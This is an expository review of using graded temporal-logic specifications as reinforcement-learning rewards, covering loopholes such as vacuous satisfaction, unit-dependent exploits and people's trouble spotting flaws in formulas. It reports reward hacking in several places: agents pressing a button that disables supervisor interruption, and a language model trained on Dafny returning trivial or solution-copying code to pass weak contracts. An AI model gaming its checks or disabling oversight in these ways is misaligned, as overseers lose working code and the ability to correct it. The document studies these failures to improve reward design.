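When a specification scores joint requirements by their minimum, progress on any requirement except the least satisfied earns nothing. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this shadowing, and others call it masking. It slows learning but doesn't create an exploit, because it doesn't change which policy has the highest minimum. A maximum has a similar effect, since progress on the weaker of two alternatives earns nothing until it overtakes the other.

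Masking is worst when a clause can't have a positive margin. Qian and Mitsch's model includes the condition that the brakes are applied with exactly full force, which has a margin of 0 when it holds and a negative margin otherwise. In a minimum, this clause would keep the total at or below 0 however safe the car was in other respects. Qian and Mitsch leave such a clause out of the minimum once it holds.

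Krsmanović and Finkbeiner keep the minimum as the measure of success and add a separate reward for progress on each of several parallel requirements. They set the progress measure to zero at the end of the run, so the agent's gains along the way cancel out and the total extra reward depends only on where the run started. The extra reward can therefore guide training without changing which policy is best. The designer has to choose its size, which affects only how the agent learns.

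### Other ways to compute "and"

Other researchers have replaced the minimum itself. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no replacement can have all the properties a designer might want. A rule for "and" should be positive only when both clauses hold, it should turn two equal margins into that same margin, and it should be smooth, with no sudden change in slope. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let one margin be 0 and the other positive. The score must be 0, because it has to change sign when the first margin crosses zero.
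2. Starting with both margins at 0, raising either one alone therefore leaves the score at 0.
3. Under a smooth rule, the effect of a very small rise in both margins is the sum of their separate effects, which is zero.
4. But two equal margins of 0.01 must give a score of 0.01, which is a contradiction.

Each alternative therefore lacks some desirable property. The arithmetic–geometric mean uses a kind of geometric mean when every clause holds and averages the violations otherwise. Its sign is correct, but its value jumps at the border between success and failure. Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a weighted average that gives the smallest margin the most weight. It has the correct sign and gives some credit for every clause, but it isn't smooth everywhere.

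Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use a smooth formula called log-sum-exp:

smoothed minimum = −(1/β) × log(sum of exp(−β × margin)).

A larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum but makes the curve less smooth. With n margins, the error can be as large as (log n)/β.

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, start from the average and subtract a penalty for the spread between the largest and smallest margins:

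score = (sum of margins − spread × erf(μ × spread)) / n.

The function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty is weak when the margins are close together. They set μ to 0.3.

The table compares the rules on two invented runs. In the unsafe run, the robot parks exactly at the shelf after passing someone at 0.9 m, so its margins are 0.2 and −0.1. In the safe run, both margins are 0.03.

| Rule for "and" | Unsafe run | Safe run | What it gives up |
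|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.10 | 0.03 | Credit for other clauses, smoothness |
| Arithmetic–geometric mean | −0.05 | 0.03 | Smoothness |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | −0.10 | −0.04 | Correct sign |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | −0.10 | 0.03 | Smoothness at some points |
| Singh and Saha | 0.035 | 0.03 | Correct sign |

Singh and Saha's rule creates an exploit here, because the unsafe run gets a positive score, higher than the safe run's. The unsafe run's score again depends on the units. If the robot measures both distances in centimetres, the spread is 30 instead of 0.3, the penalty applies in full and the unsafe run scores −10.

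The effect is stronger over time, because Singh and Saha compute "always" in the same way. Suppose the specification is "always, distance to nearest person > 1", and a robot keeps 2 m from people at 199 moments but passes someone at 0.5 m at one moment. The margins are 1 and −0.5, and the score is 0.99. A robot that stays 1.9 m away throughout never breaks the rule but scores only 0.9. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, foresaw this problem when they added averages over time to a temporal logic, and they kept positive and negative scores separate so that the two could not cancel out.

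Smoothing "eventually" with log-sum-exp makes it exploitable. If the robot hovers 0.4 m from the shelf for 200 moments, its margin is always −0.2. With β = 10, the smoothed maximum is −0.2 + (log 200)/10 = 0.33, which is more than the 0.2 it would get for touching the shelf once and spending the rest of the run far away. Li, Ma and Belta state that smoothing doesn't change which behaviour is best, but here it does if the robot has to leave the shelf at once to make room for another. If the robot can stay at the shelf, doing so is still best and scores about 0.7.

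Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need the correct sign, because an agent can learn good behaviour from a specification it never fully satisfies. They tested five rules on six simulated robots that had to run, hop or swim forward, and all six went farthest with their own rule. The humanoid covered 26.8 units with that rule and 6.7 with the minimum. Five of the tasks had safety clauses, and agents trained with their rule satisfied them in 100 of 100 test runs on four tasks and 99 on the fifth. In most of these tasks, though, safety means not falling over, which a robot also has to avoid to get far. Safety and progress conflict more for a delivery robot that can save time by brushing past people.

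A rule with the correct sign can also make learning less reliable. Varnai and Dimarogonas trained a simulated robot to keep visiting two nearby regions, with 25 runs for each rule. Their weighted average reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than the minimum. But when the robot had no extra guidance, only 60% of runs with the weighted average found a workable solution, compared with 84% for the minimum and 48% for the arithmetic–geometric mean. The failed runs settled on a route that the robot was too slow to complete in time.

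### A high average is not a high chance of success

Using the minimum avoids false positives in single runs, but the average over runs can still favour a policy that sometimes breaks the specification, as in the earlier delivery robot example. Suppose policy A has a margin of 0.2 in 90% of runs and −0.1 in the other 10%, while policy B always has a margin of 0.05. Training favours A because its average is higher, at 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17. This is an exploit of the objective, and more training makes the agent better at it.

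A would score higher than B even if its violations were as severe as possible. If the robot hits someone in every bad run, the clearance is 0 and the margin is −1, so A's average is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, which is still higher than B's. The bad runs would have to score below −1.3 to reverse the ranking, but the margin in metres can't go below −1. In centimetres, even the original violation of 0.1 m counts as −10 and brings A's average down to −0.82. The number of violations the optimiser tolerates therefore depends on the choice of unit.

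Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, and Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, treat maximising the probability of satisfaction and maximising average robustness as separate problems. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* tunes a system for both at once. Jones and colleagues (2015) also give reasons to prefer average robustness. They proved that for some systems the policy with the highest average robustness also has the highest probability of success. If no policy can satisfy the formula, all policies score equally on probability, but one that comes close still scores higher on average robustness. In their simulations, training on robustness sometimes did better on both measures when the agent had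 few practice runs.

A high average does guarantee some probability of success. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a bound that, in simplified form, is

probability of satisfaction ≥ average score / highest attainable score.

A run that violates the specification contributes at most 0 to the average, and any other run contributes at most the highest attainable score. For the delivery robot, that score is 0.2, because the shelf margin can't be larger.

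| Policy | Average score | Guaranteed probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.2 = 85% | 90% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.2 = 25% | 100% |

The bound is correct for both policies but ranks them in the wrong order. It is most informative when the average is close to the maximum. If the specification contained only the clause about people, with a maximum margin of 29, an average of 0.17 would guarantee a probability of just 0.6%.

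The proof assumes that runs have a limited length, the highest attainable score is positive and finite, and no violating run scores above 0. Singh and Saha's rule breaks the last assumption. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's full version also covers discounting and their penalty for unsafe moments. They prove a stronger result for environments without chance. If the agent has finitely many actions and can reach a positive score from almost every starting state, every policy that maximises the reward satisfies the specification with probability 1. They concede that the bound is loose in environments with chance, where a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes fails can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly.

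Capping the score can remove this advantage. If the designer caps the margin at 0.05, A averages 0.045 − 0.01 = 0.035 and B still averages 0.05. B then ranks first, and the bound guarantees that it succeeds with probability 100%. This works because B reaches the cap in every run, which may be impossible in a busier building. The designer could also give 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the average is the probability of success, but the agent would then get no credit for coming close.

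Probability of success is also only a proxy. A robot that passes someone at 0.9 m in one run out of ten violates the specification more often than one that hits someone in one run out of twenty, but most people would prefer the first robot. The average margin accounts for how severe violations are, but it also lets extra precision at the shelf offset them.

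## Can an agent satisfy a specification without doing what it was written to secure?

Many safety rules are conditional, such as "if a person comes close, slow down." In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so an agent can satisfy such a rule without ever doing B if A never happens. Computer scientists call this vacuous satisfaction. It can happen even when sensors are perfect and a specification is only ever satisfied or violated, but grading how well the specification is satisfied can give an agent a reason to prefer it.

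### A warning sign in formal verification

Engineers who use software to check hardware designs have worried about vacuous satisfaction since the 1990s. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the standard example, "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never produces a request satisfies this rule even if it can't send acknowledgments. The paper quotes IBM researchers who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment.

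In later studies cited by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues in *Vacuity in practice*, however, engineers didn't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. A related weakness occurs in program verification, where a contract can require so little that almost any program satisfies it.

An engineer can detect vacuity by replacing part of the formula and checking whether the system still satisfies the result. If the rule "if a request occurs, an acknowledgment follows" still holds after "an acknowledgment follows" is replaced with "false", acknowledgments played no part in satisfying it. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends this idea to signal temporal logic, calling a recorded signal vacuous if the rule's trigger never occurs in it.

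These checks apply to a finished design, but training searches for behaviour that satisfies the specification. The easiest way to satisfy it may be to avoid the trigger.

### Degrees can turn indifference into a preference

Suppose the delivery robot's specification contains the rule "always, if a person is within 2 m, go slower than 0.5 m/s". "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", and the robustness of an "or" is the larger of its two parts. At each moment the score is therefore

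larger of (distance − 2) and (0.5 − speed).

| Distance to person | Speed | Distance − 2 | 0.5 − speed | Robustness | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1.5 m/s | 4 | −1 | 4 | Yes |
| 6 m | 0.3 m/s | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 m | 0.3 m/s | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1.9 m | 1.5 m/s | −0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | No |

The first four cases are equal under a true-or-false reading. Under robustness, staying 6 m away at any speed scores 4, but slowing to 0.3 m/s at 1 m scores only 0.2. A robot that stops completely next to someone scores at most 0.5, and it could score higher by staying more than 2.5 m away. The score therefore mainly rewards keeping away from people, although the designer asked for slow driving near them.

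The bias also affects violations. In the last row, the robot passes someone at three times the permitted speed, but its score is only −0.1 because the rule would not have applied if the robot had been another 10 cm away. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes the same effect in a rule that a grant signal must reach 3 soon after a request signal does. In one run, the request is 1 above its threshold and the grant falls 2 short. The robustness is −1 because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is to lower the request.

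Their monitoring tool can separate the two effects. It treats the request as fixed and scores how well the system responded, which gives −2 in this run. It reports separately whether the request tested the rule at all. For the speeding robot, the response score would be −1 instead of −0.1. Separating the effects helps a designer diagnose a problem, but the response score would make a poor reward by itself because it is infinite when the trigger never occurs. The method also assumes that the trigger comes from outside the system, whereas the robot partly controls its distance from people.

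The preference for keeping away also depends on the units. If the software measured distance in kilometres, staying 6 m away at 1.5 m/s would score only 0.004, while driving at 0.3 m/s would score at least 0.2 anywhere. Training would then favour a robot that drives slowly even through empty corridors.

Joining the rule to the shelf clause removes much of the preference, because the shelf margin can't exceed 0.2. A robot that parks exactly at the shelf scores 0.2 whether it stayed 6 m from everyone or slowed to 0.3 m/s beside them. But the tie gives the robot no reason to learn to slow down, so training may teach it to avoid people instead if that is easier to learn.

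### When avoiding the trigger is acceptable

A robot that must slow down near people can also comply by keeping away from them, which may be what the designer wants. The rule exists to prevent fast collisions, and a robot that finds an empty corridor prevents them at least as well as one that slows down. But keeping away is a failure if the robot's job is to hand parcels to people, or if it empties the corridor by blocking a door.

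When an agent can satisfy a conditional rule by preventing its trigger, it matters whether the trigger is a hazard or something people are entitled to do. A hospital robot could satisfy the rule "if a patient presses the call button, arrive within a minute" by parking in front of the button so that patients can't press it, but they would then get no help.

Even when an agent does no harm by avoiding the situation a specification was written for, the designer doesn't learn how it would behave there. If the delivery robot has always used an empty corridor, the designer can't tell from its perfect score how it will behave near people when that corridor closes.

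*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) studies this problem in programs that automatically construct a controller from a specification. Such specifications often have the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the system does its job". The paper compares this to a football coach's promise to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

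Bloem and colleagues accept that a system may rightly force a purely hostile environment to break the assumption, but this is undesirable when the environment is the rest of a larger system that the controller should work with. The environment may also break the assumption on its own. A flight control system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals could stop serving every plane when 100 or more arrive at once, and would still satisfy its specification.

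A true-or-false implication counts only one outcome as a failure, the one in which the assumption holds and the system doesn't do its job. Bloem and colleagues discuss a finer scale:

| Outcome | True-or-false value | Finer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds, job not done | 0 | 0 |
| Assumption fails, job not done | 1 | 1 |
| Job done, whether or not the assumption holds | 1 | 2 |

Degrees can therefore discourage vacuous satisfaction if the designer chooses them for that purpose. The finer scale suits the flight control system, since serving planes is always desirable, but not the speed rule, where it would reward the delivery robot for driving slowly even when nobody is nearby.

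Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) show in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that a program can find such a loophole in a specification that has no degrees of satisfaction. Two robots share a maze of six cells. One must keep returning to two of the corners, on the assumption that the other keeps returning to the remaining two. Both have to use the middle cells, so a sensible controller would wait its turn. The tool slugs instead produced a controller that drives its robot into one of the other robot's corners and keeps it there forever. The other robot can no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption fails and the controller satisfies its specification without completing its own rounds.

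Majumdar and colleagues say that such tools regularly produce solutions of this kind. To prevent this, they require that the surroundings can always still fulfil the assumption. They show that no formula about individual runs can express this requirement, because it concerns what could still happen as well as what did. Robustness also measures one run at a time, so rewriting the formula would not enforce the requirement for robustness either. Their algorithm enforces the requirement separately while constructing the controller.

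### The fuzzy-logic version

Fuzzy logic has several rules for "if A then B". A common one gives the statement the degree

1 − a + ac,

where a is the degree of the premise A and c is the degree of the conclusion B. The rule reads the statement as "not (A and not B)" and uses the product for "and", which gives 1 − a(1 − c). The degree is 1 if a is 0, and also if c is 1. Complete avoidance and complete compliance therefore tie, unlike in the robustness example.

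The imbalance appears before the score reaches its maximum. Many learning programs change their behaviour in small steps, and take larger steps in directions where the score rises faster. If *a* is held fixed, a small increase in *c* raises the score by *a* times that increase. If *c* is held fixed, a small decrease in *a* raises the score by (1 − *c*) times that decrease.

Suppose the rule is "if a person is near, move at a gentle speed". A person is near to degree 0.5, and the robot drives at 1.3 m/s, which is gentle to degree 0.2 on the earlier curve. The score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. It rises at a rate of 0.5 as the conclusion's degree is raised, and at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 as the premise's degree is lowered.

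| Change | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down until the speed is gentle to degree 0.3 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Move away until the person is near to degree 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.68 | 0.08 |

Lowering the premise pays more whenever a + c is less than 1.

Early research on this imbalance concerned neural networks that label images. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, use the rule "all ravens are black" as an example. If a network labels an object as a white raven, training can make the network more confident that the object is black or less confident that it is a raven. They argue that the second correction is usually right, because most things are neither ravens nor black.

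They tested this on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images and rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". With the formula above, about 92% of the total correction went into lowering premises, and 99% of that was in the right direction. The network was 96.9% accurate with the rules and 95.0% accurate without them. With a different formula that could only raise conclusions, its accuracy was 90.6%. Lowering premises was therefore useful in this experiment, where it usually meant correcting a mistaken label.

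Most examples already had a low premise and a low conclusion, so they could still dominate training. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore passed the score through an S-shaped curve, which weakens the correction where a rule is almost certainly satisfied or violated. Accuracy rose to 97.3%. In their longer study of fuzzy operators, they found that the combinations that improved learning most no longer satisfied the usual laws of logic. A designer may therefore have to give up some of the formula's stated meaning to make it useful for training.

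He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, showed that the same imbalance can make a network's predictions wrong. Their data contained four kinds of object, each with its own colour and shape, so every blue object was a circle, every green one a square, and so on. They gave a small network labels for the shapes and a single rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". The network initially predicted the colours correctly, but after training it no longer called anything blue. With one of the two rules, it also got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them.

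Most of the objects were neither blue nor circular. Each one pushed the network slightly towards predicting that the premise was false, but together they outweighed the few objects for which the rule mattered. He et al. call this tendency implication bias. They show that the S-shaped curve doesn't remove it, because a curve that always rises leaves the direction of every correction unchanged.

One proposed remedy gives less weight to examples that already almost satisfy a rule, for instance by ignoring them. In one test, networks had to recognise photographs arranged as sums, with each kind of object standing for a digit. Given one labelled image of each kind, networks reached 86% accuracy with this remedy and 19% with the ordinary fuzzy score. In another task, with 100 kinds of image and less informative rules, the remedy improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

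Later research extends the question to reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies its rules but misidentifies the things they refer to. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) opens with a fable about this. A learner sees a white raven in an oak, and its teachers reply that it can't be a raven because ravens are black. They also reject its next answer, a green apple. They finally accept its report of a flight of black ravens, although something still seems wrong with one of the birds.

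When an image classifier lowers the truth value it gives a premise, it changes its description of the world, and that description may be wrong. An agent can act to make the premise false. After the delivery robot drives away, it really is far from people, so checking whether its labels are correct won't reveal the problem.

### Measuring vacuity in trained agents

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured how often trained agents satisfy a rule vacuously. The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added a square called "act" and another called "reset", and used the formula

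(eventually: goal) and (always: no hole) and (always: if act, then eventually reset).

One path to the goal crosses the act square and later the reset square, while another avoids the act square. Both take eight moves and satisfy the formula. To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if resetting were impossible. The path that avoids the act square would, so the reset rule made no difference to it. The vacuity of a policy is the share of its successful runs for which this is true:

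vacuity = 1 − probability that the rule mattered, given that the run succeeded.

An agent's vacuity may be high only because the environment allows nothing lower. Bacchiani therefore also calculated the lowest vacuity that any successful policy could achieve. In FrozenLake this minimum is zero, so an agent that avoids the act square could have done equally well by using it and then resetting.

Bacchiani trained agents with three rewards:

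- The task-only reward is the environment's usual reward and ignores the formula.
- The all-or-nothing reward pays once, at the end, if the run satisfied the formula.
- The shaped reward adds payments during the run as the agent gets closer to satisfying the formula.

The experiment used 50 random seeds for each reward. Bacchiani compared each agent's vacuity with the average for other trained agents that had almost the same success rate and task reward.

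| Reward | Average difference in vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |
| All-or-nothing | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, 44 of the 50 agents had above-average vacuity. These agents used the reset rule less than agents whose reward ignored it. The shaped reward had the opposite effect, which counts in favour of grading. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with larger and smaller rewards, other training settings and a second learning algorithm to check that the result didn't depend on one set-up.

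The shaped reward's extra rewards, however, depend on how far the run is from satisfying the formula, not on robustness. Like Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's reward for progress, they leave the best policies unchanged and affect only which of those policies the agent finds. Rewarding robustness can change which policy is best, as it does when avoiding people scores 4 and slowing down scores 0.2. The experiment supports rewarding progress towards satisfaction, but it doesn't test rewards for larger margins.

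### An interruption button and other tasks

Another experiment used a grid in which a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal. The agent can press a button that disables the interruption. The formula required the agent to reach the goal and never press the button. Agents trained on the task-only reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents trained on either formula-based reward pressed it in none of 50, and satisfied the formula half the time, the highest rate possible in that environment.

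This result concerns a conflict between two objectives, and Bacchiani doesn't count it as evidence about vacuity. It shows that an explicit rule can prevent an exploit the designer foresaw. The task-only reward had no penalty for pressing the button, so the experiment doesn't show that a formula works better than a hand-written penalty would.

The other tasks had varied results:

| Task | Rule examined | Result |
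|---|---|---|
| Taxi | After a maintenance warning, visit the maintenance point | Every agent avoided the warning, so none tested the rule |
| Office with decorations | Never touch a decoration | A free detour made the rule irrelevant with every reward |
| Office with coffee and mail | Collect both, in either order | Each order went unused in about half the policies, with no clear difference between rewards |
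| Water tank | After switching mode, stay in the new mode for a while | The tank forced agents trained on the formula to use the rule; the best task-only policy earned more by sacrificing satisfaction |
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | After repeated contact with bombs, avoid the next one | The shaped reward produced a satisfying policy in 28 of 28 runs, the other two in none |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving enemy | After coming close to the enemy, move away | The shaped reward succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, the other two in none |
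| Absent supervisor | Avoid punishable behaviour when the supervisor is away | All 50 agents with the shaped reward always satisfied the formula; the others did so half the time |
| Whisky and gold | Never take the whisky, which makes later actions unreliable | Both formula-based rewards succeeded in 50 of 50 runs; the task-only reward succeeded in 27, but caught up with longer training |

In the taxi task and the office with decorations, vacuity was the same whichever reward the agents received. Shaping helped most by making a specification learnable. In the two large grids, agents with the shaped reward succeeded within 3,000 practice runs, while those with the all-or-nothing reward still failed after 2 million. Vacuity can't be compared in these grids, because an agent that never satisfies its specification can't satisfy it vacuously.

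### Testing whether a rule influenced training

Bacchiani proved that weakening a rule, retraining the agent and comparing the results can be a misleading test of whether the rule influenced the agent. If some policy always satisfies the original rule, it also always satisfies the weaker one, so it earns the highest possible reward under both. If the two trained agents behave differently, they may only have found different policies from the same set of equally good ones.

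To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications for training agents. They contained 4,526 places where a designer could change part of a formula. Only 631, about 14%, passed a first set of checks. In 3,482 places, the change gave the same formula as a change somewhere else, so an experiment couldn't isolate the effect of one part. These figures show how hard it is to test published formulas, not that agents trained on them behave vacuously, because Bacchiani trained no agents on them.

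Bacchiani also ran a test that avoids the problem, using two incompatible formulas in FrozenLake. One required the agent to visit the act square and the other forbade it, with the same task reward for both. In all 50 training runs for each formula, the agent learned to satisfy the formula it was given, and the two groups took clearly different routes. Formulas can therefore influence what agents learn, even though weakening a rule may not show this.

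All the environments in these experiments are small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. FrozenLake is the only one in which equally successful agents differed clearly in vacuity depending on their reward. In larger systems, Bacchiani says, researchers would have to estimate vacuity from samples, and Bacchiani recommends adding test situations that force the trigger to occur. For the delivery robot, a designer could close the empty corridor, have someone stand in the only remaining one and measure the robot's speed as it passes.

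## Does an explicit specification let people find its loopholes in advance?

A designer will think to test the delivery robot's speed rule by closing a corridor only if they have already noticed that the robot can satisfy the rule by avoiding people. Advocates of graded specifications expect designers to spot such gaps before training starts, because the formula is readable. Studies of people reading formulas give little support for this. In one training experiment, a language model also exploited weak contracts that were written out in full, although the faults were easy to explain once someone had read the model's answers.

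### What a formula makes explicit

A formula specifies how a score combines its clauses and what each clause requires. A designer can also write down how the machine measures each predicate, but that isn't part of the formula. The delivery robot's formula requires it to end its run at the shelf and to stay more than 1 m from people throughout. A reader might notice that the robot may pass people at full speed as long as it stays 1.1 m away. But reading the formula won't reveal the covered-lens problem, because the formula doesn't include the camera software's rule of reporting 30 m when it detects nobody.

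The designer can write down a separate assumption, such as "whenever a person is within 5 m, the reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance". The robot can't include this in its score, because it never knows the true distance, but an engineer can test it with a tape measure. This is more useful than adding the clause "always, the lens is clear" to the formula, because the robot would then need a way to measure whether the lens is clear, and the formula wouldn't describe that measurement either.

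### Can people tell what a formula permits?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people judge formulas in signal temporal logic. Their 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. The formulas constrained a blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid, where blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. For each formula and starting position, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether some satisfying plan would lose (a loophole), or whether no plan could satisfy it.

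Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the formulas in the full set were sound, so someone who always answered "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve formulas, so they were usually right about the sound ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they thought of one winning plan.

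Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. Participants did no better when the researchers translated the formulas into English or drew them as decision trees, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the poor results. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable or transparent, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

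The researchers warn against applying their figures directly to real engineering. The task was new to everyone, most participants were novices, and nobody had software to help. In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to help people by making them work through examples. The 55 participants chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50%. Two groups had to draw runs that satisfied the formula before they answered, either three winning runs to approve it or one losing run to reject it. Software checked that one group's runs satisfied the formula.

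| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% |
| Drawing without checks | 66% |
| Drawing with checks | 67% |

These differences were not statistically significant, even though the groups that drew runs spent about twice as long on the task. When a formula had a loophole, people who missed it were more likely than people who found it to have drawn runs that satisfied the formula. They could follow the formula, but drawing three good runs doesn't show that no bad run satisfies it. One participant instead imagined a robot that was trying to get caught and asked whether the formula would stop it. That is a better way to look for loopholes because it starts from the behaviour the designer wants to rule out.

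Specialists make mistakes with simpler formulas too. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 answers about linear temporal logic, a true-or-false relative of signal temporal logic. Respondents recruited through a specialist symposium, some short of time, were wrong 8% of the time when deciding whether a run satisfied a formula, 20% when describing a formula in English and 34% when writing one. For "red is on exactly once", 14 people, including specialists, wrote a formula meaning "eventually red is on, and from the next moment it is always off". That formula lets red come on any number of times before it goes off for good. If a designer made the same mistake with "the robot crosses the ward exactly once", the robot could cross repeatedly, provided it eventually stopped.

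Readers also tend to think a formula forbids more than it does. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,261 answers from users of an online tutor, of which 23% were wrong. The most common error, in 29% of the wrong answers, was to assume an "always" that wasn't in the formula. For example, someone might read "whenever a person is within 2 m, go slower than 0.5 m/s" as requiring the robot to stay slow from then on, when it may speed up as soon as the person is 2.1 m away. A reader who makes this mistake won't look for behaviour they wrongly think the formula forbids.

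### Judging examples instead of formulas

Software can help people by showing what a formula means in particular cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger, which generates examples from a formula so that its author can check them against the intended meaning. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found the tool useful for correcting their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations.

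Experiments support a related tool, PICK, which Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) present in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. A language model turns a description into several candidate formulas. PICK then finds concrete runs on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each run. PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it. In the tests on linear temporal logic, novices who used PICK did as well as people with training in the logic. The tool required a moderate amount of work from users. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that they judged a median of 8 runs when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine.

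For the delivery robot, two candidate specifications might be "eventually at the shelf" and "eventually always at the shelf". A run in which the robot touches the shelf and drives away satisfies only the first. A designer who would have overlooked the missing "always" can easily see that this run is not a delivery.

However, examples that separate the candidate specifications may not expose a loophole they all share. They also won't reveal a measurement fault if they show only which predicates hold at each moment. If the camera lens were covered, the example would show a robot that never comes near anyone, and the designer would accept it.

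Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to find runs that barely satisfy a formula, such as a robot passing someone at 1.01 m, and showing these to people as edge cases. This would be an advantage of degrees over true-or-false results. But exploits can also have very large margins. The covered lens, for example, has a margin of 29 on the clause about people. A designer would also need to see the highest-scoring runs, because training favours those.

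Language models do not yet write specifications reliably. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that the models often fail to capture the intended requirement. When a program was faulty, they had trouble distinguishing a specification that matched the requirement from one that merely matched the program. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some specifications that were too weak but still passed a formal check, and tests on particular cases exposed them. For four programs with faulty specifications, adding cases that were supposed to fail led the model to a correct specification every time.

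### A language model exploits weak contracts

Dafny is a programming language in which code can carry a contract, a list of conditions on its inputs and outputs. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input. This is close to an ideal case for explicit specifications because the proof covers cases that nobody tested, and the contract refers to values that the computer holds exactly, so the check doesn't depend on sensors.

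Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model to write code for given Dafny contracts. The model got full reward if the verifier accepted the code and partial reward if the code only compiled. On tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan then read some of the answers and found three patterns:

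- Some contracts required almost nothing. In a task about packing cowbells, the contract only required the result to be at least 0, so the model returned 0.
- Some contracts contained the solution. In a task about farm areas, the contract defined a helper function that computed a × b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal it. The model simply called the helper.
- The model also settled on standard templates that compiled, even when the verifier couldn't prove them correct.

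These patterns have different causes. The cowbell program is useless because the contract left out the actual task. The farm program returns the right answer for every permitted input, so it fails only to serve Tan's purpose of teaching the model to work out solutions itself. The templates were rewarded because of the partial credit for compiling, which Tan set by hand, and not because of a flaw in any contract.

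Tan discovered all this by inspecting the model's answers to five tasks, recorded at intervals during training. The statistics also contained warning signs: the amount of code the model added fell sharply, and its answers soon stopped changing. Five tasks are enough to show how the model earned reward without doing the work, but not what share of the 58.1% it earned that way.

To fix this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score a larger collection of 2,334 tasks from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the contract expressed the task, and on how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 tasks. Training on them was much harder, and the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. In a later run, a larger model had up to four attempts, with the verifier's error messages, and solved 31.1% of held-out tasks by the end. That run also penalized the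 model 0.5 for changing the contract or adding statements that make the verifier assume what it should prove.

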